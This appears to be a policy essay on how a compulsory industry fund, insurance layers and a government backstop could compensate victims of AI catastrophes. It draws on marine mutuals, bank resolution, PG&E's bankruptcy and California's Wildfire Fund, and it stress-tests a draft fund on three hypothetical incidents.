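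Shipowners pay a smaller exit charge, known as a release call. A club can ask members for more money until it closes the accounts for a policy year, so an owner who leaves usually pays a percentage of that year's premium to be free of later calls. The percentage falls as the year's claims become clearer. The Swedish Club's *P&I Insurance* (2026) lists a charge of 15% for 2025/26 and 2026/27 and 5% for 2024/25. West P&I charges the same for the two later years and 7.5% for 2024/25. Both clubs closed 2023/24 without asking for more.

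A 15% charge would be far too low for an AI fund. Each developer in the example contributes $600 million a year, so a developer that left would pay $90 million and could avoid a $4 billion call.

### Terms for joining and leaving

If membership is compulsory, as Erdélyi and Erdélyi wanted, a legislature needs a way to enforce it. Tanker owners have to carry liability insurance because nearly all major oil terminals turn uninsured ships away. According to CSIS, the rule is so effective that the United States and its European allies sharply reduced Iran's oil exports in 2012 by cutting off tankers' access to insurance.

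The closest equivalent for AI would be to require developers to prove membership before they sell access to their models. That would miss a model that does damage during testing, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. Cloud companies could catch developers earlier by checking membership before hosting very large training runs. Some developers own their data centers, though, and would have to report directly to a regulator.

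The law also has to define what counts as one member. Under the nuclear rules, a plant with six 120-megawatt reactors counts as one reactor and owes at most $165.9 million after an accident. If each reactor counted separately, the plant would owe up to $995.6 million. Reactors below 100 megawatts owe nothing after an accident, and one company has designed a plant with up to six 77-megawatt reactors. AI developers could divide themselves into subsidiaries much more easily than a utility can redesign a reactor, so a fund should charge each corporate group as one member.

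A developer that leaves the fund should remain liable for harm from any model it trained or released while it was a member, even if the harm appears after it leaves. Otherwise, a developer that discovered a dangerous flaw in its own model could resign before anyone was hurt. Members might also leave after learning of a near miss at a rival. A long notice period, perhaps two years, would make that harder. The fund could also keep a departing member's collateral until claims were no longer likely.

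New members raise the opposite problem. A startup might never open if it had to help repay the cost of a catastrophe that happened before it existed. Exempting it would give it an advantage over older developers that were still paying. A surcharge on all AI sales would treat both alike but charge customers for a disaster they didn't cause.

### Foreign developers and open models

A port can refuse an uninsured ship from any country, and a US law could similarly apply to every developer that sells to Americans. Collecting a call from a company with few US assets would be much harder, so the fund would need foreign members to post collateral before an incident.

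Other governments may prefer their own arrangements. CSIS reports that China is building a national risk-reserve system for AI with state-controlled insurers, mainly to encourage Chinese companies to use AI. Countries could keep separate funds and help each other after the worst incidents. A nuclear treaty works this way, but the NRC estimates that it would currently add only about $57 million for an accident in the United States. In 2007 Congress decided that nuclear suppliers should pay the US share of the treaty's costs. In early 2025 the Department of Energy was still working on the formula for their payments.

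Open models are even harder to cover, because the developer can't recall copies that others have downloaded. The fund could require a payment at release, but the copies might be in use for years and earn the developer nothing. Only the richest companies could afford a charge high enough to cover the risk, while a lower charge would make other members pay part of the cost. A foreign developer that gives its model away may also have no American sales for a membership rule to apply to.

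The fund must then decide whether to pay people harmed by a non-member's model. British motor insurers jointly compensate victims of uninsured and untraced drivers. A similar rule for AI would let the fund pay before investigators had established whose model was responsible. But if non-members' models caused half of all covered harm, members would pay as much for non-members' accidents as for their own, and would have to charge more than their non-member competitors. That is a good reason for taxpayers to cover harm caused by non-members' models, even if developers pay for everything else.

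### Plans for layered AI cover

*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes three layers of cover for the most capable AI models, with private money paying first, industry money next and the government last. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the July 2026 report by Trout and colleagues, and the CSIS paper use the same order but give the layers different roles.

| Proposal | Pays first | Pays next | Pays last |
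|---|---|---|---|
| Stetler | Compulsory private liability insurance | An industry pool for recurring losses below catastrophe level | Federal reinsurance for extreme losses |
| Trout and colleagues | Private cover, about $500 million | An industry pool in the low tens of billions of dollars | Government |
| CSIS | Each company's own retention | An industry layer that collects after an incident | A federal backstop, introduced in stages |

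The dollar amounts are CSIS's interpretation of the July report, which describes its own proportions as illustrative. The report also suggests catastrophe bonds as a supplement, though such bonds provide only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber insurance market.

Stetler's pool would be the easiest to fund in advance, because frequent small losses are more predictable than rare large ones. But the largest developers can already pay for small losses, and the government's share would begin at a lower level of damage. Under the other two plans, the industry would pay for part of a catastrophe, which gives developers more reason to prevent one but exposes the pool to the risk of members failing together.

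Suppose the industry pool in the July plan has a limit of $20 billion. After one $30 billion incident, private cover pays $500 million, the pool pays $20 billion and the government pays $9.5 billion. Now suppose the shared cause strikes all six developers, at a total cost of $180 billion. If the pool's limit applies to each incident, its members owe $120 billion and the government owes $57 billion. If it applies to the whole year, the members owe $20 billion and the government owes $157 billion. The choice of rule would shift $100 billion between developers and taxpayers in what they owe. If the developers couldn't pay anything, taxpayers or victims would bear $177 billion under either rule.

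A small retention also weakens deterrence. If the six developers shared the $20 billion equally, the one that caused the incident would pay $3.3 billion plus at most the first $500 million. With $10 billion in assets, it would lose less than 40% of what it could have lost in court. Nuclear operators also share costs equally, but a careless one loses its reactor too. An AI model can cause a catastrophe without damaging its developer's equipment. Under Friedman's exhaustion threshold, the developer would pay its $10 billion first, the pool could cover the rest, and the government would owe nothing.

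In September 2026, Dattani, Kvist and Trout argued for a mutual that could run the middle layer. They argue that courts are too slow to manage AI risk, and that most lawsuits end in settlements drafted by lawyers, while the industry needs experts to investigate what went wrong. According to the July report, traditional insurers would bring expertise to such a mutual but not most of the money. A mutual would probably be better than a government agency at investigating incidents, but it wouldn't solve the capacity problem, since its money would come from the same few developers.

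CSIS wants Congress to prepare a federal backstop but introduce it in stages, after building a database of AI incidents and finding out which losses insurers exclude. It says a backstop approved without such data would be "authorized in the dark." But the database will fill up with small incidents long before it contains many catastrophes, so Congress could wait a long time for the evidence that matters most. If a catastrophe came first, officials would have to improvise, as they did over a weekend for Silicon Valley Bank. CSIS also says that if private insurance develops well, the backstop will never pay and so will cost nothing. However, Merton's work on deposit guarantees shows that a guarantee can be a valuable subsidy even in years when it pays nothing.

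Some of the people behind these plans have a commercial or institutional interest in them. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) sells AI insurance and employs all three people who wrote the mutual proposal. Its staff also led the July report, whose 37 authors include people from other insurers, OpenAI and Anthropic. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes licensing private organizations to verify AI systems, sponsored the CSIS paper, which recommends such licensing. A Fathom employee also helped write the July report, so CSIS's support for that report's layered design is not entirely independent. The arguments may still be right, but none of these groups has much reason to ask whether ordinary regulation would achieve the same result at lower cost.

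### A liability shield and a backstop

The best argument for public money is that taxpayers already bear the risk. Trout and colleagues point out that after a large enough disaster, the government would help victims and vital industries whatever it had said beforehand. If it commits to this in advance, it can charge for the commitment and require better security in return. It could also give insurers summary results from classified tests of AI models, which no private inspector could produce.

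They add that the reaction to a disaster can cost more than the disaster. They put the economic cost of the September 11 attacks at about $150 billion in today's money, with less than $60 billion of that from direct losses of life and property. They estimate that an AI disaster that did $100 billion of direct damage might cost the US economy several trillion dollars over five years if insurers and investors pulled out. That figure depends on a series of assumptions about panic, but a backstop would address one part of the problem, the withdrawal of insurers.

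A government can charge for such a promise. Pool Re, Britain's terrorism insurance pool, has an unlimited state guarantee and pays the Treasury a yearly premium for it. It has operated for more than thirty years without using the guarantee, according to its *Annual Report 2024–2025* (2025).

Opponents doubt that governments will charge enough. The Price-Anderson Act, the US nuclear liability law, sets a fee for federal indemnity at $30 a year per thousand kilowatts of heat output, before any reduction. A large reactor producing three million kilowatts of heat would pay $90,000 a year, however well its owner ran it. Critics of the act also regard its liability limit as a subsidy, because it spares the industry part of the cost of the worst accidents. Even Trout and colleagues, who favor government backing for AI, call the US terrorism program a "straight subsidy" and cite evidence that it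 has made companies less careful.

In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out having the government take over AI companies' liability. He told CNBC that the companies were asking for this while warning of a possible extinction. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) quotes him as calling this "good business for them, bad business for the American people." He said the companies had to take responsibility and could slow down whenever they wanted.

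Bessent was rejecting a liability shield, which reduces what a developer owes. A backstop pays victims and can leave the developer's debt unchanged. Suppose a developer with $10 billion in assets causes $50 billion of harm, and the other developers' pool provides $20 billion. In this example, the shield protects all $10 billion of the developer's assets.

| | Developer pays | Pool pays | Government pays | Victims receive |
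|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $10 billion | $20 billion | $0 | $30 billion |
| Shield only | $0 | $20 billion | $0 | $20 billion |
| Backstop only | $10 billion | $20 billion | $20 billion | $50 billion |
| Both | $0 | $20 billion | $30 billion | $50 billion |

The shield costs victims $10 billion if there is no backstop, and taxpayers the same amount if there is one. Bessent's objection therefore applies fully to the second and fourth rows. It applies less to the third, where the developer loses everything before the government pays, although Bessent might still object to taxpayers covering the rest.

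Some proposals would limit developers' liability in exchange for inspections. A California bill, SB 813, would protect developers from some liability if a licensed private body had certified their AI system. An Ohio bill would presume that a verified system's developer was not liable for the kinds of harm the verification covered, unless a victim had clear and convincing evidence of serious misconduct, such as hiding a risk from the inspectors. AI Frontiers objects that these inspectors would lose nothing if they were wrong, whereas an insurer would have to pay. If a fund relied on such certificates, it could also have to bear the whole loss because the developer owed nothing.

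The Price-Anderson Act caps the nuclear industry's liability, but above the cap it commits Congress only to reviewing the accident and taking "whatever action is determined to be necessary" to compensate the public. The president must propose compensation plans within 90 days of a court's finding that damages may exceed the cap. Congress can provide public money or tax the reactor owners, but the act doesn't specify how much money there will be or where it will come from. Trout and colleagues and CSIS both describe the government as the final layer of this system. If an AI law copied the wording, developers' liability would be capped, but victims of the largest catastrophes would have to wait for Congress to vote on compensation above the cap.

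## Paying victims and dealing with a failed developer

A fund with enough money still has to get it to victims. If the developer has failed, someone also has to decide what happens to its staff, its models and the customers who depend on them. Banking handles both jobs through a procedure called resolution, in which an authority takes over the failed bank, pays the protected claims, and sells, runs or closes the business. No US agency has that power over AI developers.

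### How the FDIC handles a failed bank

US banks can't file for bankruptcy, according to Holland & Hart's *What's Happening with Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank*. Instead, the agency that granted a bank's charter closes it, often on a Friday, and the FDIC takes control. By then the FDIC has usually spent weeks secretly looking for a buyer. In the most common arrangement, a healthy bank takes over the insured deposits, and the failed bank's customers immediately become customers of the healthy bank. If no bank wants the deposits, the FDIC sends checks, usually starting within a few days. Most people can use their insured money on the first business day after the closing, according to the FDIC's *What Happens If a Bank Fails?* (2008).

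If a large bank fails before the FDIC has found a buyer, the FDIC can move the business into a temporary "bridge bank" and run it. It did this with Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 and sold most of the business to First Citizens Bank a little over two weeks later.

The FDIC takes over the claims of the depositors it has paid and recovers what it can from the bank's assets. Uninsured depositors share in the proceeds, followed by general creditors and then shareholders. The last two groups usually get little or nothing, according to the FDIC's *When a Bank Fails*. Selling the assets can take years, so the FDIC sometimes pays uninsured depositors an advance, usually within 30 days of the closing, as its *Dividends from Failed Banks* explains. Suppose a customer has $400,000 in a bank that fails on a Friday. She can use the insured $250,000 on Monday. If the FDIC is confident of recovering at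 least half of the uninsured deposits, it can advance her $75,000 within the month and pay more later if the assets sell well.

Paying depositors quickly helps stop bank runs. In the Indian bank run that Iyer and Puri studied, even insured customers had a reason to withdraw because the insurance paid out slowly.

### Taking over an AI developer

Supervisors can close a bank while it still has some capital, but a developer would normally choose for itself when to file for bankruptcy. Its managers might spend months looking for a rescue while using up money that could have paid victims. An AI catastrophe could also make a healthy developer insolvent in a day, leaving no time to find a buyer.

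The most urgent job would be to secure the model weights, which are computer files that an employee with the right access could copy in hours. A stolen copy would reduce what a buyer would pay and, if the model was dangerous, would put it beyond anyone's control. On the first day, the receiver (the official in charge of the failed company) would have to restrict access, find every copy held by cloud companies, and make sure the security staff still got paid. A bankruptcy judge has no expertise in this. A government security agency is a more plausible choice, but no law assigns this job to one.

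Selling the weights creates a conflict of interest. The fund would want the highest price, because the proceeds would repay what it had spent on victims, but the highest bidder might be unfit to hold a dangerous model. A milder conflict arose in 2025, when the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt and put its customers' DNA data up for sale. More than two dozen states sued to stop it from selling the data without customers' consent. The conflict would be worse if the fund were a mutual, because its members would be the most likely buyers and would also gain the most if their rival closed. An authority independent of the fund and the industry should therefore decide whether the developer survives and who may buy its models.

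Keeping services running is harder after an AI developer fails than after a bank fails. Deposits keep their value when they move to a new bank, but a model that has just caused a catastrophe may cause another if it stays online. The receiver might switch customers to an older model, or keep the service open only for hospitals and others that couldn't replace it quickly. Many companies already have a second provider, so two or three months might be enough time for most of them to switch.

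Keeping a failed developer running for months could be expensive. Suppose it has $2 billion in cash, earns $600 million a month and spends $900 million. Running it for six months would use up $1.8 billion that could otherwise go to victims. That would make sense for victims only if a buyer would pay at least $1.8 billion more for a working company than for its parts. If the main reason for keeping the service open is to protect hospitals or the power grid, it would be fairer for taxpayers to cover the loss than for victims to.

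Staff are the hardest part of the business to keep. AI researchers get much of their pay in shares, which would become worthless in a resolution that put losses on the owners first. Retention bonuses of $5 million each for 200 key people would cost $1 billion, and the money would go to some of the people who built the model that did the damage. Without the bonuses, a buyer might get little more than computers, contracts that customers were trying to leave, and model weights that would be out of date within a year.

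Much of this work has to happen before a failure. Large US banks must give regulators plans for winding themselves up. An incident fund could likewise require each member to keep an up-to-date list of every copy of its weights, its essential customers and the staff needed to run each service. It could also require each member to set aside enough money to keep its security team working for several months.

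### Sparing the firm that caused the harm

Even after a developer causes a catastrophe, Friedman writes, "it might be better to keep such a firm afloat" if, for example, it is close to a safety breakthrough or if less careful companies, including foreign ones, might acquire its people and technology.

The objection to a rescue is that it rewards the company that caused the harm. Every developer could claim to be close to a breakthrough. The developer with the most powerful models could make the most convincing claim about foreign buyers, so the company capable of the worst accident would also have the best case for a rescue. An expected bailout also limits what a company stands to lose and so weakens its reason to take care, an effect Trout calls "charity hazard".

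Friedman's reasons, though, apply to the research team and the models, not to the shareholders. The Silicon Valley Bank resolution kept the business going while its owners lost their investment. An AI authority could do the same by moving a developer's staff and models into a new company, replacing the managers, canceling the old shares and giving the new ones to the fund. The fund would then sell those shares to recover what it had paid victims. That would preserve most of what Friedman wants to protect without letting the owners profit from it. The case for sparing the old company would then depend on whether the researchers would agree to move.

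### What ordinary bankruptcy does

Without a special law, a failed developer would most likely file for reorganization under Chapter 11 of the US bankruptcy code, as Character Technologies did in October 2026. Filing removes most of the advantage of suing first, because it freezes lawsuits, and creditors of the same rank then share what is left in proportion to their claims. The company usually stays in business under its own managers while it negotiates a repayment plan, and most suppliers can't cancel a contract just because the company has filed. A regulator can still enforce safety law against it.

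But bankruptcy treats victims worse than a bank's resolution treats depositors. Depositors rank ahead of a bank's general creditors, while people with injury claims are normally general creditors themselves. Suppose a developer has $10 billion in assets and owes $6 billion to lenders who hold its data center equipment as collateral, $4 billion to suppliers and other lenders, and $16 billion to victims. The secured lenders collect their $6 billion, which leaves $4 billion to cover $20 billion of claims, so victims get 20 cents on the dollar, or $3.2 billion. If the law ranked them ahead of other unsecured creditors, they would get the full $4 billion. An incident fund that had already paid the victims would take over their claims, so their rank would also determine how much the fund recovered.

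Victims also have to wait, often for years. A small business that lost its records to an AI agent might close before it was paid, and an injured person who needed money for treatment might settle for a fraction of what her claim was worth.

Victims who don't yet know they have been harmed are the least able to protect themselves. The asbestos manufacturer Johns-Manville filed for bankruptcy in 1982, and a trust for people its products had made ill began paying in 1988. The trust paid early claimants generously and nearly ran out of cash within two years, because far more people fell ill than expected. Since 1995 it has paid no more than 10% of each claim's value. Something similar could happen if an AI coding tool hid a flaw in thousands of programs and attackers found it years later.

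An incident fund could handle both problems much as the FDIC handles uninsured depositors. If it had $12 billion, $15 billion in known claims, and an estimated $15 billion in claims that might still appear, it could start by paying 40% of every claim and raise the percentage later if fewer claims arrived than expected. Known victims would get $6 billion within weeks, and the other $6 billion would be reserved for people who hadn't yet discovered their losses.

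### PG&E's bankruptcy

California's electric utilities provide the nearest working example of a fund meant to keep investors from leaving an industry with catastrophic liabilities. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) supplies about 16 million people. Its equipment started several of the state's large wildfires in 2017 and the Camp Fire in November 2018, which killed 85 people and destroyed more than 18,000 buildings. California courts hold utilities liable for property damage from fires their equipment starts, even if they took reasonable care.

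PG&E's shares lost more than 80% of their value in the ten weeks after the Camp Fire began, and rating agencies cut its debt to junk, meaning that they saw a substantial risk of default. Facing more than $30 billion in possible claims, the company filed for bankruptcy on January 29, 2019. Because bankruptcy courts can let new lenders be repaid before older creditors, PG&E could then arrange $5.5 billion in new financing, and customers still had electricity.

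PG&E left bankruptcy on July 1, 2020. Under its plan, insurers that had already paid their customers for fire damage received $11 billion, local governments received $1 billion, and a trust for victims received $13.5 billion. Half of the trust's money was supposed to be $6.75 billion in PG&E shares, but the shares were worth far less than that when the trust received them. Many victims' compensation therefore depended on the stock price of the company responsible for the fires. The trust first paid 30% of each approved claim and had raised that to about 70% by 2024.

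The old shareholders were able to keep part of the company because the plan treated $13.5 billion as full payment of the victims' claims, which it turned out not to be. In a bank's resolution, shareholders would have received nothing until everyone ahead of them had been paid. If an AI developer paid its victims in shares, the victims would also have a financial interest in seeing it grow fast and release new models, whatever they thought of its safety record.

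PG&E could promise so much because it had a lasting business to pay from. It owned the only electricity grid in most of its territory, regulators set its prices to cover its costs, and its customers and power lines couldn't move to a competitor during its 17 months in bankruptcy court. A bankrupt AI developer could lose most of its value in that time.

### The California Wildfire Fund

California set up its Wildfire Fund in July 2019, while PG&E was still bankrupt, so that the state's three large private utilities could keep raising money. To join, PG&E had to settle its bankruptcy by June 30, 2020, which pressured victims to accept its settlement plan. A 2025 law, SB 254, closed the original account to new fires and created a second account. The figures below come from the California Catastrophe Response Council's *Meeting Materials, August 6, 2026*.

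| | Original account | Second account |
|---|---|---|
| Fires covered | July 12, 2019 to September 19, 2025 | After September 19, 2025 |
| Planned size | About $21 billion | Up to $18 billion |
| From utility shareholders | About half | $5.1 billion from 2029 to 2045, plus $3.9 billion if the account is likely to run out |
| From electricity customers | About half, through charges that run until 2036 | $9 billion from 2036 to 2045 |
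| Assets on June 30, 2026 | $15.1 billion | None |

The charge for the original account brings in about $900 million a year from 11.5 million customers, or nearly $80 each on average. The state can borrow against future charges if it needs cash sooner.

The fund reimburses utilities, which pay the victims. A utility covers the first $1 billion of claims each year, itself or through insurance. It then settles further claims, and the fund reimburses it if it used "reasonable business judgment" in settling them. Regulators decide later whether the utility had been careful. If it hadn't, it must repay the fund, normally up to 20% of its shareholders' equity in its network. For Southern California Edison, the cap is $4.3 billion, according to Claims Journal's *Edison CEO Warns Wildfire Impasse Risks Higher Customer Bills* (2026). An AI fund could follow the same order, so that victims don't have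 to wait for a ruling on the developer's conduct.

The safety conditions work mainly through a certificate. To get one, a utility needs an approved fire prevention plan, a safety committee on its board and executive pay linked to safety. Regulators presume that a certified utility was careful unless someone raises "serious doubt" about its conduct. *California's Wildfire Fund Faces Depletion* (Halvorsen, 2026) describes this rule as part of a system that shifts costs to customers. A utility loses the cap if it has no certificate or if it consciously disregarded public safety. The utilities also had to spend $5 billion on fire prevention without earning their usual profit on it. These conditions give managers good reason to keep the certificate, but it is based largely on plans and procedures, and Edison had a valid one when the Eaton fire started.

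The fund did help with credit ratings. Rating agencies had downgraded Edison and San Diego Gas & Electric in early 2019 and threatened further downgrades, but both companies kept investment-grade ratings after the law passed. PG&E has found it harder to recover. Its chief executive, Patti Poppe, said in October 2026 that its credit rating "is a major issue that must be solved" (DiGangi, 2026, *PG&E needs wildfire policy reform to manage tail risk, CEO says*).

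It did much less to speed up payments. After the Dixie Fire of July 2021, PG&E had to pay out $1 billion before it could draw on the fund, and that took almost three years. The California Catastrophe Response Council expected the last settlements for that fire and the 2019 Kincade Fire in 2026. By the end of June 2026, the fund had paid $1.13 billion for the two fires together. It pays only 40% of eligible Kincade claims because PG&E was bankrupt when that fire started.

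### The Eaton fire

The Eaton fire broke out near Los Angeles on January 7, 2025, killing 19 people and destroying more than 9,400 buildings. Fire officials concluded that Edison's equipment started it, according to Claims Journal's *Edison Equipment Blamed for Deadly Eaton Fire in Los Angeles* (2026). By the fall of 2026, about 38,000 plaintiffs had filed around 2,000 lawsuits, according to DiGangi's *Lack of wildfire reform is having 'dire and escalating impacts'* (2026). The first trial is due in January 2027.

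Nobody knows yet whether this one fire will empty the original account. Estimates of insured losses presented to the council ranged from $7 billion to $22.8 billion. Edison has settled with two insurers for an average of 55 cents per dollar they had paid their customers. If every insurer settled at that rate, their claims would cost about $4 billion to $12.5 billion. Claims for deaths, injuries, uninsured property and damage to public land would add to that. After PG&E's share, the account has a little under $20 billion to pay with, including money it hasn't collected yet. The fund's chief financial officer told the council in May 2026 that the fire could use up all of it.

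To pay some victims faster, Edison opened a program in October 2025 that makes a settlement offer within 90 days of receiving a fully documented claim. By June 25, 2026, about 12,000 people and organizations had applied, and Edison had paid 2,100 of them a total of $341 million, or about $162,000 each. The fund agreed to advance Edison money every week after the first $1 billion so that the company wouldn't run short of cash. But the number of plaintiffs kept growing, and in October Dixon (2026), in *Why quick compensation hasn't replaced Eaton fire lawsuits*, was still asking whether the program would attract more than a fraction of survivors. Stone (2026), in *What Eaton Fire survivors need to know*, reported that applications were due by November 30 and that the deadline for lawsuits was also approaching. Fast payment can replace a lawsuit only if victims think the offer is close to what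 a court would give them.

The 2025 law prevents claims from the Eaton fire from using up money meant for future fires. But the second account, which is meant to hold that money, is empty, and its administrator has until the end of 2028 to decide whether to start collecting for it. A state study estimated that a fund with a 75% chance of lasting 20 years would cost $36 billion, twice the second account's planned size.

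In 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom and the utilities pushed for a law that would have limited fire claims. Survivors opposed it as a rescue for the companies that had started the fires, according to *Wildfire Survivors Push Back Against Newsom-Led Utility Bailout* (Baratta, 2026). Lawmakers blocked the plan. A different bill was intended to get survivors paid faster, according to *California Legislature to vote on wildfire reforms* (ABC News, 2026). *Wildfire liability bill dies without a vote on final day of session* (CalMatters, 2026) reports that Newsom and the utilities opposed this bill, which died without a vote when the session ended.

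Shares in both Edison's parent company and PG&E plunged as the plan collapsed, although PG&E had nothing to do with the Eaton fire. Fitch, a rating agency, lowered its outlook for Edison to negative, and PG&E postponed $2 billion of investment. The shares fell partly because investors lost the limits on claims they had hoped for. But the utilities' liability cap also disappears if the fund runs out of money, so a fire at one company can expose the others' owners to unlimited losses that the fund can no longer reimburse. Edison's chief executive, Pedro Pizarro, wanted lawmakers to make the cap permanent and said in September that a special session to deal with the problem was still possible.

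An AI fund that copied this rule could spread investor panic from one developer to all six. A permanent cap would prevent that, but victims would go unpaid after the fund ran out unless the government covered the rest. A safer design would promise investors nothing that depended on the fund's balance and would keep a separate, already funded account for the next incident. At $30 billion an incident, the six developers in the earlier example would have to raise $60 billion before the fund could pay for one catastrophe and still fully cover another.

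## Testing a draft fund on three incidents

Bank regulators test banks by estimating how they would cope with a hypothetical recession. We can test a draft incident fund in the same way, using hypothetical disasters. In this draft, six developers each have $0.5 billion of liability insurance and $10 billion of assets that victims can reach. A $20 billion pool backs them. The developers have already paid in $5 billion, and after an incident they must contribute up to another $15 billion if called on, or $2.5 billion each.

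All of these amounts are invented. The results also depend on five assumptions:

- Nobody disputes who is liable or for how much, and the money arrives at once.
- The responsible developer uses up its insurance and then its assets before the pool pays anything.
- The $10 billion is what each developer has left after its advance contribution, and no other creditor has a claim on it.
- A developer with no assets left pays no call. The others pay in full.
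- The pool can spend everything on one incident, and it shares the money among victims in proportion to their unpaid losses.

### How realistic the amounts are

The insurance figure is probably too high. Even OpenAI's reported cover of up to $300 million may be overstated, since Insurance Journal (2025) notes that another person put it significantly lower. Anthropic warns in the prospectus for its public share offering that insurers may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to Zeballos-Roig's *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*.

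The draft's asset figure of $10 billion is far too low for Anthropic. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic had more cash than any non-bank company except Google and Berkshire Hathaway, according to *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the amount at $131 billion, but also counts roughly $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power. Suppose Anthropic caused $60 billion of harm and collapsed, and its suppliers claimed $200 billion for broken contracts. If all creditors ranked equally, victims would collect only about $30 billion of the $131 billion. The $10 billion figure better fits a smaller developer, or a large one that has spent most of its cash.

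### Katrina and COVID-19 as yardsticks

Friedman compares possible AI catastrophes with Hurricane Katrina and the COVID-19 pandemic. Katrina cost the United States $125 billion in 2005, or $200 billion in 2024 prices, according to *Costliest U.S. Tropical Cyclones*, a list from NOAA, the federal weather and ocean agency. In this test, Incident A causes $5 billion of harm, about as much as Hurricane Zeta in 2020. Incident B causes $60 billion, about as much as Hurricane Andrew in 1992. Incident C causes $1 trillion, five times Katrina's cost in 2024 prices.

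The draft fund could pay at most $28 billion for an incident at one developer. Fifteen hurricanes from 1992 to 2023 each cost more than that in 2024 prices.

The best-known estimate for COVID-19 is $16 trillion. Cutler and Summers, in their appendix to *The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus*, reached it in 2020 by adding four forecasts:

- $7.6 trillion of lost economic output through 2030
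- $4.4 trillion for 625,000 early deaths, at $7 million each
- $2.6 trillion for lasting illness among survivors
- $1.6 trillion for a year of extra anxiety and depression

The USC Schaeffer Center's *COVID-19's Total Cost to the U.S. Economy Will Reach $14 Trillion* (2023) later estimated lost output alone at $14 trillion from 2020 to 2023. It describes this as 20 times the cost of the September 11 attacks, which implies that the attacks cost about $700 billion, while Trout and colleagues estimated $150 billion. A gap this wide is a reason not to base the fund's trigger on total economic loss.

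A fund that paid only legal damages would owe much less than $16 trillion for a similar pandemic, because US courts seldom compensate people who lost business but suffered no injury or property damage. Payments for the deaths alone could still exhaust the fund. At the September 11 fund's average of $2.1 million per family, 625,000 deaths would cost $1.3 trillion, so Incident C is not an absurdly large test.

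### What each layer pays

In Incident A, one developer causes all the harm. In Incident B, a shared flaw causes $15 billion of harm at each of four developers. In Incident C, a single developer is again responsible.

| | Incident A | Incident B | Incident C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | $5 billion | $60 billion | $1 trillion |
| Insurance pays | $0.5 billion | $2 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Responsible developers' assets pay | $4.5 billion | $40 billion | $10 billion |
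| Prepaid money pays | $0 | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Calls pay | $0 | $5 billion | $12.5 billion |
| Unpaid | $0 | $8 billion | $972 billion |
| Share of losses paid | 100% | 87% | 2.8% |

### Incident A: the pool isn't needed

Victims would get the same $5 billion if the pool didn't exist. Once they know the total harm, they have no reason to rush to sue before other victims do, but in the first weeks nobody may know whether it is $5 billion or $50 billion. The pool could calm them by advancing its prepaid money and collecting it from the developer later, but the draft doesn't allow this.

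The developer has $5.5 billion left. Investors may hesitate to give it new money, and the pool does not help them because it pays only after the developer's assets are gone. The developer's insurers have lost $0.5 billion and may raise their prices or exclude AI at the next renewal. Other members owe nothing, so they have no new reason to leave.

### Incident B: half the pool is missing

Four of the six members can't pay a call because they have already spent everything on their own victims. The pool therefore raises $10 billion instead of $20 billion, which doesn't cover the $18 billion of unpaid losses.

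Whether victims rush depends on how the pool shares the money. Each failed developer leaves $4.5 billion unpaid. Under the draft's equal-sharing rule, every victim recovers 87% and gains nothing by hurrying. If the pool instead paid each developer's victims in turn, the first two groups would recover everything, the third 77% and the fourth 70%. Lawyers would then have good reason to get their clients' cases decided first.

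Investors in the two surviving developers would wonder whether those companies' models had the same flaw. The pool would also be empty. Each survivor would have $7.5 billion left after paying its call, but refilling a $20 billion pool would cost each of them $10 billion. The survivors would probably leave or press for the fund to close. Because calls are fixed at $2.5 billion, one member's departure wouldn't raise the other's bill. Victims would instead lose the departing member's $2.5 billion, unless members who left still owed calls for earlier incidents.

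Insurers would have the most reason to run, since the same flaw could produce claims from thousands of the developers' customers. Trout and colleagues write that after September 11, insurers excluded terrorism so widely that companies couldn't meet the insurance conditions in their bank loans, which grounded airlines and halted construction projects. After Incident B, the many insurers whose policies still don't address AI would have to decide quickly whether to cover it. The draft gives them little reason to stay, because it doesn't limit what they might owe the developers' customers.

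The $8 billion shortfall could easily be larger. By one estimate that Trout and colleagues cite, AI companies account for roughly three-quarters of the US stock market's returns since ChatGPT appeared, so a catastrophe might cause a crash that reduces the value of developers' assets. If the four failed developers' assets sold for half of what the draft assumes, the unpaid losses would rise to $28 billion.

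### Incident C: too large for any pool of six

If all the harm were deaths compensated at $2.1 million each, $1 trillion would correspond to about 476,000 deaths. The $28 billion would give each family about $59,000. Equal sharing would still remove the advantage of claiming first, but a promise of less than three cents on the dollar would reassure few people.

The five other developers would each owe $2.5 billion, which they could afford. Their investors would worry more about whether the government would let them keep operating than about the payment. Members might want to leave before anyone changed the law to make them pay more, and insurers would have even more reason to exclude AI from their policies than after Incident B.

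If Anthropic's $131 billion replaced the $10 billion, the total payment would rise to $149 billion, still only 15% of the harm. The pool's $17.5 billion would then be a small part of what victims received.

### Would any developer have waited?

This fund probably wouldn't give the developer a reason to delay. Suppose a three-month delay would cut the chance of Incident C from 1% to 0.5%. The delay would prevent $5 billion of expected harm but save the developer only $50 million, because the developer can lose no more than its $10 billion. The fund doesn't change that $50 million. If the developer's contribution fell by the full amount that the delay saved the pool, the developer would save another $87.5 million.

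For comparison, Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion and its adjusted operating margin as 11%, which works out to about $20 million of profit a day. The developer's own saving equals about two and a half days of that profit, and the lower contribution would bring the total to about a week. Without any fund, a developer with $131 billion to lose would save $655 million from the same delay, or about a month of that profit. So a rich developer's own assets give it a much stronger reason to wait than the draft fund does.

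In Incident A the fund gives the developer no extra reason to wait, because the pool pays nothing. In Incident B it slightly weakens the developer's existing reason to wait. Without the fund, a developer that avoided the shared flaw by testing for longer would keep its $10 billion. With the fund, it would owe $2.5 billion toward the other developers' victims, so being careful would save it only $7.5 billion. Smaller calls on careful members would restore some of that saving but leave the pool with less money.

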